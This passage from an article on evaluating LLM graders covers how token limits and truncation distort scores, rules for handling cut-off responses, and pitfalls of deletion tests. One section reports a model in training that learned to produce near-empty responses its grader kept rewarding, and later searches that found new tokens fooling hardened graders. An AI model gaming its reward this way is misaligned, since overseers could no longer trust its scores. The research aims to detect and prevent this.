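| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.991 → 0.714 | 0.988 → 0.479 | 0.781 → 0.807 |

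All five graders gave the truncated responses lower scores for instruction following, by between 0.171 and 0.684. Four of them also gave much lower scores for relevance, by between 0.369 and 0.545.

The exception was Granite-4.2-30B, whose relevance score fell by only 0.013. Its correctness score was 0.935 for the other responses and 0.936 for the truncated ones, and its faithfulness and hallucination scores barely changed. The flat relevance score is the hardest to defend because, according to the researchers, nearly all the truncated responses consisted of repeated, unrelated or fabricated text after the feedback, and the relevance prompt included an instruction to penalize unrelated information. The other four graders evidently did penalize it in the same responses.

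GPT-6.1 Sol was the only grader to give the truncated responses a higher completeness score, 0.807 compared with 0.781. The researchers count this as a failure because the score moved in the wrong direction, but their own description of the responses suggests otherwise. If the extra text came after the feedback, the feedback was complete when the limit stopped the model, and nothing a student needed was missing. The completeness prompt asked graders to deduct points for missing clinical content, not for extra text, so truncation should not change the score for most of these responses.

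The rise is also tiny. If GPT-6.1 Sol had scored four of the 35 responses one step lower on its five-step scale, the truncated responses would have had the lower average. The two groups contain responses to different scenarios, which could easily produce a gap of this size.

By the same reasoning, the other four graders' small drops in completeness scores need an explanation. A few responses may have lost part of their feedback, since the description covers only "nearly all" of them. The rambling may also have lowered the graders' opinion of the whole response, including qualities it didn't affect. To find out, the researchers could delete the extra text from each truncated response and have the graders score it again. A grader that scores completeness correctly should give both versions about the same completeness score.

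The graders disagreed about whether the extra text was fabricated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged a hallucination in 51.4% of the truncated responses and 18.1% of the others, while Qwen3.8-27B flagged 22.9% and 20.3%. The researchers suggest that the text may have been off-topic but not invented, which would explain why Qwen3.8-27B lowered its relevance score so much and flagged so few extra hallucinations. This would not explain Claude's figures. No dental expert has yet reviewed the responses.

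### Limits that make models look less capable

A tight limit can also distort an evaluation of a model's ability. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) examines this for routing, the practice of sending each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. Routing is worthwhile only if an evaluator can identify which questions each model can answer.

Four Gemma 4 models of different sizes responded to 51,689 questions and tasks. A language-model grader gave each response 2 if it was correct and complete, 1 if it was partly correct or incomplete, and 0 if it was wrong. A question counted as unsolvable if none of the four models got a 2, and 17.0% of the questions met this definition.

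Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and MedQA, consist of multiple-choice questions, so Garg and Sagtani could also check the chosen letter against the answer key. A 256-token limit cut off 65% of the MMLU responses, and a 512-token limit cut off 57% of the MedQA responses. On MMLU, the grader gave the largest model full marks on 58.3% of questions, but the model had chosen the right letter on 82.1% of the questions where a program could find a letter in its response. For the smallest model, the figures were 42.4% and 53.2%. The largest model's lead over the smallest was therefore 15.9 percentage points by the grader's scores, when the true figure was closer to 28.9.

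The grader also made more MMLU questions look unsolvable. It classed 20.5% as unsolvable for all four models, but the largest model got only 17.9% wrong according to the answer key.

Garg and Sagtani attribute these gaps partly to truncation, but they never isolate its effect, and their MedQA results suggest that it isn't the whole cause. The limit cut off more than half the MedQA responses, yet the grader gave the largest model full marks on 88.8% of questions, when the model had chosen the right letter on only 83.3%. Garg and Sagtani suggest that confident medical prose raised the grader's scores even when the chosen letter was wrong.

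Most truncated responses to MMLU still contained an answer. Across the four models, a program found an answer letter in about 91% of responses. Even if every response without a letter was truncated, at least 56% of all responses were truncated but contained one. In many of these cases, the model had evidently chosen an answer and run out of room while explaining it.

The grader may have been justified in withholding full marks from such a response. Its instructions reserved a 2 for complete responses, so the right letter with half an explanation could fairly earn a 1. The mistake was to treat every score below 2 as evidence that the model couldn't answer the question. Garg and Sagtani recommend setting output limits high enough to cut off fewer than 5% of responses, and reporting the truncation rate.

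### What to do with a cut-off response

Evaluators can't always avoid truncation, and how they handle it can affect scores more than the choice of model. In *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning about time, Qwen3.5-9B ran out of tokens before giving a valid answer in 41 of 180 responses to one task. Its accuracy was 74.10% excluding those responses and 57.22% counting them as wrong.

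Evaluators commonly use one of five rules, each used to measure something different. The middle column shows what happens to the burn answer if the limit cuts off the advice about seeing a doctor.

| Rule | Score for the burn answer | Question the rule answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as it stands | 11 out of 15 | How good is the text that the user received? |
| Count it as wrong | 0 | How often does one attempt under this limit produce a finished answer? |
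| Exclude it | None | How good are the answers that the model finishes? |
| Regenerate it with more room | Whatever the new answer earns | How well can the model do without this limit? |
| Tell the grader to ignore the cut | 11, with no deduction for the broken sentence | Was the model doing the task properly up to the cut? |

**Scoring the response as it stands** suits an evaluator who wants to know what users experience, and it gives credit for advice given before the cutoff. A blank response earns nothing under this rule or the next.

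*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten models on legal contracts. For each contract, a model had to decide whether the text supported, contradicted or didn't mention each of 17 statements. Two small Qwen models could use 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. In 17 responses across several experiments, they used the entire allowance on reasoning and gave no final answer, and the study counted those responses as wrong.

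Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure how often a single attempt with stated settings gives a usable decision. A lawyer who receives no decision can't use the reasoning instead, so the researchers counted every missing label as incorrect. The penalty can be large when one response contains many answers. In the main test of 123 contracts, the smaller Qwen model ran out of tokens six times and lost 102 of its 2,091 labels, or 4.9%.

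They treated a second attempt or a higher limit as a different configuration, with its own accuracy and cost, and they included the time and tokens from failed attempts in the cost figures. When they counted how often a model repeated the same wrong label, they left out missing labels, because a missing label is not evidence that the model would have repeated the mistake.

This rule is harsher when the response contains something useful. It would give the burn answer a 0, although the user could still use it to treat the burn. On MMLU, it would have failed thousands of responses that contained the correct answer letter.

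**Excluding the response** keeps the limit from lowering the score directly, but assumes that the unfinished answers would have been as good as the finished ones. This is often doubtful because a model probably reasons longest about the questions it finds hardest. The rule also favors models that fail by exceeding the limit. A model that finishes only the 60 easiest of 100 questions and gets 57 right scores 95%, which is higher than the score of a model that finishes all 100 and gets 85 right.

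The gap between including and excluding truncated responses is easy to calculate. If r is the share of responses that the limit cut off, then

score with them − score without them = r × (their average score − average score of the others)

For *LexKairos*, r is 0.228 and the two averages are 0 and 0.741, so the gap is −0.169, matching the 16.9-point difference between its two figures. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the size of this product as an upper bound on how far truncation could have shifted a model's result. The bound holds only if the truncated responses, given more room, would have done no better than the others. If all 41 truncated legal answers had been correct, accuracy would have been 80%, which is 22.8 points above the lower figure.

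Some evaluators therefore limit how many responses they will exclude. *LatentMD* dropped truncated responses, but left one model out of its main comparison because 19.2% of its responses had reached the length limit. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, counts truncated responses as unanswered. If more than 15% of a model's responses in one setting are truncated, it still reports the score but leaves it out of the ranking.

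Excluding the truncated responses changed one conclusion in the dental study. With them included, the graders favored the Granite model over the Qwen model on instruction following and relevance, among the versions trained on 2,000 examples. Without them, neither difference met the researchers' standard. Both results are useful to a developer because the first shows that students would currently get better responses from Granite, and the second suggests that most of its advantage would disappear if Qwen finished its responses before the cutoff.

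**Regenerating the response** with a higher limit makes sense when the original limit was arbitrary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the mathematics benchmark MathArena considers rerunning a model with another provider if the first provider's limit cuts off many answers. But a higher limit can still cut off many answers. When *GVS5H* raised the limit for Qwen3.8-27B from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, the model still reached it in 124 of 500 runs, down from 150.

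| How *GVS5H* handled the limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens, runs without code counted as failures | 66.8% |
| 250,000 tokens, runs without code counted as failures | 70.0% |
| 128,000 tokens, runs without code excluded | 71.8% |

With the higher limit, the model solved 16 more tasks, but only 14 more runs produced any code, so some of the gain must have come from something else, such as longer reasoning in other runs or chance. Regenerating only the truncated responses also gives the model a second attempt at the questions it most likely failed, and other models don't get that second attempt. Rerunning every question with the new limit is fairer.

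A prompt that produces shorter reasoning can have the same effect with fewer tokens. In *LexKairos*, legal experts helped the researchers write instructions that set out the necessary steps. The average output fell from 4,430 characters to 1,310 on the task with the 41 truncated responses, and the researchers report that performance stayed on par with unrestricted reasoning.

**Telling the grader to ignore the cut** suits questions that don't depend on how a response ends. In one part of *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), every response stopped at 150 tokens, and a grader had to decide only whether it was a real attempt or broken output. The grader's instructions were not to count the cut, or any unclosed brackets or quotation marks, as a defect. However, an opening such as "Sure, here is the answer" with nothing after it still counted as invalid, even though the limit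 might have caused it. The same instruction would make no sense for a grader that scores completeness, because that grader should notice a missing ending.

The choice of rule also affects training when the score is used as a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, cites one study in which penalizing truncated responses made the reward noisier, presumably because sound reasoning loses its reward when it runs long. Another study left truncated responses out of training, which helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long.

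### When the grader runs out of tokens

Graders that reason before giving a verdict can also be cut short. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) studied a measure that accepts a mathematical solution only if most of several grader runs approve its reasoning. A run that uses all its tokens on reasoning returns no verdict, so it can't count as an approval. If one of three runs approves a solution and the other two run out of tokens, the solution fails even though no run rejected it.

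To see how much this mattered, the researchers recalculated the results with every unfinished verdict counted as an approval. The difference is the maximum amount the grader's limit could have lowered the score, since some unfinished runs would have ended in rejection. The same check would work for a deletion test, where a tester might otherwise mistake a missing verdict for a low score and credit the grader with noticing an omission.

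### Training graders on truncated answers

Truncated answers can also be used as training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many graders accepted responses with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:", as matching a reference answer. They discovered the problem when a model in training began to produce almost nothing but these responses and its grader kept rewarding them.

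To fix this, they took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini answer them, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually just describes what the solution will do. They labeled these fragments incorrect, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and trained new graders on the whole set. The table compares three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on ten empty or nearly empty responses across five benchmarks.

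| Training | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Ordinary graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Ordinary answers plus truncated ones | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement. The truncated answers removed most of the remaining problem without making the grader noticeably worse at normal grading.

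Gupta and Joshi note in their survey, which covers research up to September 2026, that the method has been tested only on fixed sets of responses. Training is a harder test because the model can search for new ways to fool its grader. Other researchers trained graders to reject specific tokens that had fooled them, which prevented collapses during training. But a new search found other tokens that the improved graders accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

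The method is also a weak test of whether a grader would notice an ordinary omission. A first sentence that only announces a solution never contains the answer, so "incorrect" is always the right label. But an answer cut off later may already have given the right result, as most of the truncated MMLU responses probably had. Labeling such answers incorrect would teach the grader to reject good ones. A developer training a grader on partial answers would need labels that reflect what each answer still contains, such as 11 out of 15 for the burn answer without its last sentence.

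## How deletion tests can mislead

A deletion test can fail a good grader or pass a bad one. When a good grader fails, the test was usually invalid. A bad grader can pass even when every test case is valid, because it can lower its score for the wrong reason.

Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE to separate the ways in which a test can be invalid. The tool first writes a recipe, which describes an edit and its expected effect on the score, and then writes cases, which are actual pairs of texts. A case is valid only if three conditions hold:

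1. The recipe suits the criterion that the grader applies.
2. The edited text really contains the change that the recipe describes.
3. The expected relation holds for this particular pair of texts.

If A, Z and I stand for these conditions in order, and J for a valid case, then

Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the share of cases that meet one condition among those that met the earlier ones. Ludwick and Hsiao measured the factors for SANE and for the Judge Reliability Harness, the RAND tool by Dev and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests for both tools, and no human reviewed them. The tests were for graders of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity.

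| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe suits the criterion | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Edit was really made | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Expected relation holds | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Valid cases (product) | 0.568 | 0.606 |

About four in ten candidate cases from each tool were therefore invalid. The harness lost more cases at the first step because it applies the same seven recipes to every grader, and 10 of the 35 recipe-grader pairs didn't suit the criterion. SANE writes new recipes for each grader, but its edits failed more often.

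Invalid cases can greatly lower a careful grader's pass rate if nobody removes them. Suppose 56.8% of the cases in a suite are valid, and the grader gives the expected result in 95% of the valid cases and 10% of the invalid ones. If the tester keeps every case, the grader's pass rate will be 0.568 × 0.95 + 0.432 × 0.10, or about 58%.

### A deletion that breaks each condition

A deletion test can mislead when it expects a lower score for a quality that the deletion doesn't affect. For example, deleting a sentence from a polite answer about a museum's opening hours and 12-euro ticket shouldn't lower its score from a toxicity grader, because the answer has no toxicity to remove. To catch this mistake, the tester has to compare the expected result with the grader's instructions, because reading the edited texts won't reveal it. In practice, the mistake is more likely with faithfulness, which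 sounds as though it should fall when facts are removed.

Now suppose the grader scores completeness, so the recipe is suitable, and the tester asks a language model to remove the ticket price. The model writes "A ticket costs a little over ten euros." This makes the price vaguer but doesn't remove it. Deletions may fail in this way more often than the table suggests, since Fox and colleagues had difficulty removing every trace of a fact.

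The third condition can fail even after a perfect edit. Suppose the model deletes "A ticket costs 12 euros", but the answer also says that a family of four pays 48 euros, the same as four single tickets. A reader can still work out the price, so a grader may be right to leave the completeness score unchanged.

Chen and colleagues study scientific claims that go further than their evidence, and they measured how often an edit has its intended effect. Three annotators read each pair of texts without knowing which one had been edited. The majority judged that deleting the conditions under which an effect was observed made the claim go too far in 33 of 35 cases, and that deleting a hedge did so in 48 of 58. In the other 12 cases, a grader that didn't react to the deletion would have agreed with the majority of annotators.

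Edits meant to be harmless can break the third condition too. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler, it added phrases such as "as is often observed", which introduce a claim that wasn't in the evidence. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators judged that the claim had changed in 67.4% of them. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list reduced the share to 10.9%. Without that check, a good grader would have changed its score and failed the invariance control.

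Human reviewers can check all three conditions, but what they see affects how reliable their approval is. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of graders for research agents, annotators saw the original and edited text side by side, along with the scores that the edit was supposed to lower. They labelled each edit valid, invalid or ambiguous, so doubtful edits didn't have to count as valid. But showing annotators the expected result may encourage them to agree with it. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding which text was edited.

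A tester should also publish the deletions they reject. These are probably not a random sample, because repeated facts are harder to remove, and readers can only see this bias from the rejected cases. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which alters facts in the passages that an answer relies on, runs five checks on each edit and keeps the failures visible.

### Passing because of a broken ending

The answer "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at" is obviously unfinished. A grader or a program that checks for a final full stop can mark it down without comparing it with the user's question about weekends or ticket prices.

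The tester can check whether the broken ending explains the drop by adding the start of an unnecessary sentence, such as "The museum shop also sel", to the complete answer. This text looks cut off but contains everything the user asked for. A small deduction for untidiness is reasonable, but if the score falls as far as it did for the truncated answer, the original drop is no evidence that the grader noticed missing content. The tester can also move the cut to the end of a sentence, although this may leave other traces, such as a list that skips from step 2 to step 4 or a reference to "the second option" without a first.

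A more general control is to run a simple program on the same test. Chen and colleagues trained programs to predict which answer a benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public benchmarks, the programs were right on 54.7% to 67.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a plain deletion test, a program that always picks the longer text is right every time.

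Removing one clue can create another. Chen and colleagues report that the designers of RewardBench, one of the four benchmarks, tried to stop length from giving away the right answer by avoiding pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. As a result, picking the shorter answer was right in 59.7% of pairs. A tester who adds length controls to a deletion test should therefore run the simple program again on the whole set. The program should also get the same input as the grader, because a grader that scores one answer at a time can't compare lengths.

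### Passing by lowering every score

A grader can also pass a deletion test by being harsh. Llama-3-70B, for example, withheld full marks from most harmless rewrites as well as from damaged answers. An invariance control, which checks whether harmless rewrites keep their marks, reveals this only if the tester reports its result separately.

Chen and colleagues measure S, the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R, the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. A grader that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither grader is useful, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for both. Chen and colleagues therefore never report R without S, and they treat R as uninterpretable if S falls below a minimum set in advance.

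Seven graders gave numerical scores, with a cut-off for each chosen to keep S at or above 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319. The most sensitive grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. For the two edits that only delete text, the average R was 0.379 for removing conditions and 0.210 for removing hedges. The graders changed their verdicts after only 3% to 8% of the harmless edits, so they were reacting to the deletions, but they missed most of the deletions.

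As defined, R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. A deletion test should count only changes that match the expected relation.

### Passing because the deletion was large

If a tester deletes half of an answer, the grader needs to notice only one of the missing facts to lower the score. Suppose it notices each missing fact with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. It will mark down an answer that lacks ten facts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but an answer that lacks one fact only 20% of the time. The tester should report a detection rate for each amount deleted and include answers that lack only one necessary fact.

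A grader may notice that something is missing but not how much. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 insert errors into radiology reports and asked graders to count them. The graders found most of the false findings, but when more than one finding was missing, every grading method undercounted. A test that checked only for a lower score could have counted each of those reports as a success. Asking for the number of missing findings, or checking that the score keeps falling as more are removed, would show whether the grader notices how much is missing.

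### Planted and natural omissions

Graders could do better on omissions planted by a tester than on those a model makes itself. The tester chooses what to delete, and the deletion can leave an abrupt transition that a grader notices. A model may leave something out because it does not know it or does not think it matters, and the rest of its answer still reads smoothly.

Li and colleagues found that planted omissions are hard to make subtle. A filter rated how subtle each planted error was, and a model had up to three more attempts to improve any that scored below 4 out of 5. Of the 2,092 items, 431 never reached that score, and 254 of those were omissions of something critical. But leaving out all 431 items changed no grader's accuracy on omissions by more than 1.7 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the worst at detecting omissions. Other testers can run the same check by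 rating their deletions for subtlety and recalculating the results without the obvious ones.

Natural omissions also tend to come in groups. When Fox and colleagues ran their pipeline on real notes from commercial products, it marked an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, versus 1.1 in their benchmark, although it checked about as many facts per note in both. This helps explain why both detections and false alarms rose so sharply on the real notes. A threshold that works on notes with one planted gap may not work on real ones.

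The obvious control is to test the grader on omissions that people have found in ordinary outputs. This also requires a reliable way to identify complete outputs, which is difficult. In a related audit of clinical notes, the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was.

Machine translation researchers faced the same problem before language-model graders were common. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) argued that test translations should contain errors a system made on its own, because results from artificially induced errors might not apply to natural ones. They collected translations in 18 language directions and had professional translators mark what was missing. Omissions were generally harder to detect than invented content, so planted deletions can't be the only cause of that difference. However, the detectors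 were translation metrics rather than today's graders.

Natural errors can be a biased sample too. Good translation systems make few serious errors, so Dale and colleagues used existing detectors to find suspicious translations. A set chosen only this way would contain mostly omissions that detectors can already find. To reduce this bias, they also included randomly chosen translations.

A tester can also check whether the kind of fault they plant occurs in ordinary outputs. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in the records of medical agents. The benchmark's grader detected 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The researchers then ran a rule-based checker on 587 unedited runs that the grader had accepted. In nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the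 laboratory result that justified this decision. The skipped check therefore does occur in ordinary runs, although much less often than in the test.

### A false result caused by truncated test items

Mistakes in the testing software can produce faulty test items. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case in which accidental truncation made a large effect appear where none existed.

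Ballı compared how well graders recognise faithful answers in Turkish and English. For each Turkish passage, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, HaluEval. Three graders then had to pick the faithful answer from each pair.

Ballı reports a measure called "selection accuracy", but the paper's method section defines it as how often a grader makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. On this measure, GLM-5.2 scored 0.96 in English but only about 0.64 in Turkish. The other two graders scored 0.99 and 0.85 in Turkish.

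Ballı checked the result in several ways, and each check seemed to support it:

- **A larger sample.** The low score first appeared with 50 items. With 500, the 95% interval was 0.60 to 0.68.
- **A plausible cause.** Technical reports on earlier and current GLM models suggested that the developer had paid little attention to languages other than Chinese and English.
- **A controlled experiment.** When Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's score rose from 0.61 to 1.00. Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with answers by one particular model.

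The real cause was a software setting that limited both the graders' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens. That is enough for a grader to write "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's answers to about two words. Gemini's answers went through a separate part of the software that didn't have this limit.

More data couldn't reveal the fault because every new item had it too. The experiment with a second writer correctly pointed to DeepSeek's answers rather than the Turkish language, but Ballı misread the reason. Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45, and had explained why such short answers would be hardest for GLM.

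Ballı found the fault only by reading the raw answers. Of the answers meant to contradict the passage, 81.0% were the start of a conversational opening such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, and 6.8% were other fragments, so none was usable. When the two answers were identical, the grader had no correct choice.

For the corrected run, Ballı raised the answer limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek not to use conversational openings. The share of usable answers rose from 0% to 98.8%, and GLM scored 1.00 on 80 items. The 32-point gap was clearly false, but the rerun doesn't show how much each change contributed because both were made at once.

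The truncation also distorted a real effect. Ballı tested whether graders preferred an answer with a bullet point in front of it to the same answer without one. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, and 81% of the time when they had at least 16 words. A tester who saw only the results for the truncated answers would have concluded that DeepSeek preferred answers without a bullet point. GLM chose the bulleted version 89% of the time for the short answers and 65% of the time for the long ones.

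### Reading the items before calculating anything

Ballı recommends four steps for every combination of writing model, language and prompt:

1. Read 15 to 20 of the generated texts in full.
2. Report how long the texts are.
3. Report how many are identical to their source, and how many are fragments or begin with a conversational opening.
4. If the share of faulty texts reaches 10%, fix the software or exclude that combination before calculating any results.

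The number of texts to read comes from a formula. If a fraction p of the texts are faulty and the reader wants to see at least one of them with probability C, the number needed is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty text, a reader must check 13 texts if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Fifteen texts are therefore enough to find a fault as widespread as Ballı's, but if only 5% are faulty, a reader who checks 15 has a 46% chance of seeing none of them. Ballı presents these thresholds as a worked example from one faulty dataset, not as a general standard, and acknowledges not having applied the steps to the English benchmark.

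In a deletion test, the reader should check each original response alongside its damaged copy, since a length limit may have cut either one short. These pairs should include every type of deletion and every model that writes the edits.

### What a rule-based deletion proves

Ballı argues that edits made by a fixed rule are safer because a program can check them. To show this, Ballı wrote a program that changed the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences but skipped some at random. Comparing the texts before and after correctly identified all 20 skipped edits. The comparison was certain to work, since a skipped edit leaves the sentence unchanged, but it shows how easy the check is. The tester has no comparable check when a language model is asked to write a wrong answer, because no rule determines exactly what the text should be.

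Ballı names *BabelJudge* as an example of the safer design. A program can reapply the benchmark's truncation rule to the original and confirm that the result matches the damaged copy exactly. Checking only that the two texts differ isn't enough, because a copy that a token limit had accidentally cut short would also pass.

An exact match shows that the software made the intended edit, which is SANE's second condition, but not that the original was complete. Ballı's five-token limit also cut the faithful answers, which averaged 2.1 words. If a tester had used them as the originals for a rule-based deletion test, every damaged copy could have matched the rule exactly, but the test would have been worthless because the originals were already cut short.

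An exact match also does not show that the quality fell. A rule that removes the last sentence may remove a safety warning or just a polite closing. Rule-based deletion makes it possible to confirm that text is gone, but someone still has to decide whether the criterion depends on that text and whether the rest of the response makes up for its loss.

In MAWILE, Hassell and colleagues require each type of edit to come with a statement of when it applies, how the verdict should change and what needs checking. For example, a rule for deleting the last sentence could apply only when that sentence contains something on a list of required facts. A person would still need to check the list, but the tester would no longer have to assume that every deletion makes the answer worse.

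### Whether passing predicts good grading

Ludwick and Hsiao tested whether graders that pass more of SANE's tests also agree better with human judgments. They ranked 11 models by the share of SANE's valid faithfulness tests each passed, and again by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in 777 examples from FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.852. With the Judge Reliability Harness's tests in place of SANE's, the correlation was 0.100.

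The harness gave similarly high pass rates to models of quite different quality, while SANE's pass rates covered a range 2.87 times as wide. But the comparison favoured SANE by using 165 valid cases from SANE and only 55 from the harness. For a grader that passes 90% of its tests, the standard error of the pass rate is about 2 percentage points with 165 cases and 4 with 55. When the models' pass rates are close together, the extra noise from using fewer cases can easily change their ranking. Repeating the comparison with 55 randomly chosen SANE cases would show how much of the difference comes from the number of cases.

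Eleven models is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for SANE's correlation is about 0.5 to 0.96, and the interval for the harness's is about −0.5 to 0.7. The result is good evidence that SANE's ranking is related to the human one, but weaker evidence of how much better SANE's ranking is than the harness's.

Three runs of GPT-5.2 voted on whether each recipe and case was valid, and no person checked their decisions. If GPT-5.2 tends to misjudge a certain kind of case, all three runs will usually make the same mistake. This is a particular concern for deletions because the validator has to confirm that a fact is absent, although it is given both versions of the text.

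The most important limit for deletion tests is that Ludwick and Hsiao compared rankings only for faithfulness, because both tools could test it and a benchmark with human labels was available. Deleting a sentence often shouldn't change a faithfulness score, and the reported correlation covers all of SANE's faithfulness tests together rather than deletions alone. To find out whether deletion tests identify good graders of completeness, researchers would need to rank a set of graders by their results on valid deletions and by their agreement with people on naturally incomplete answers, then compare the two rankings.
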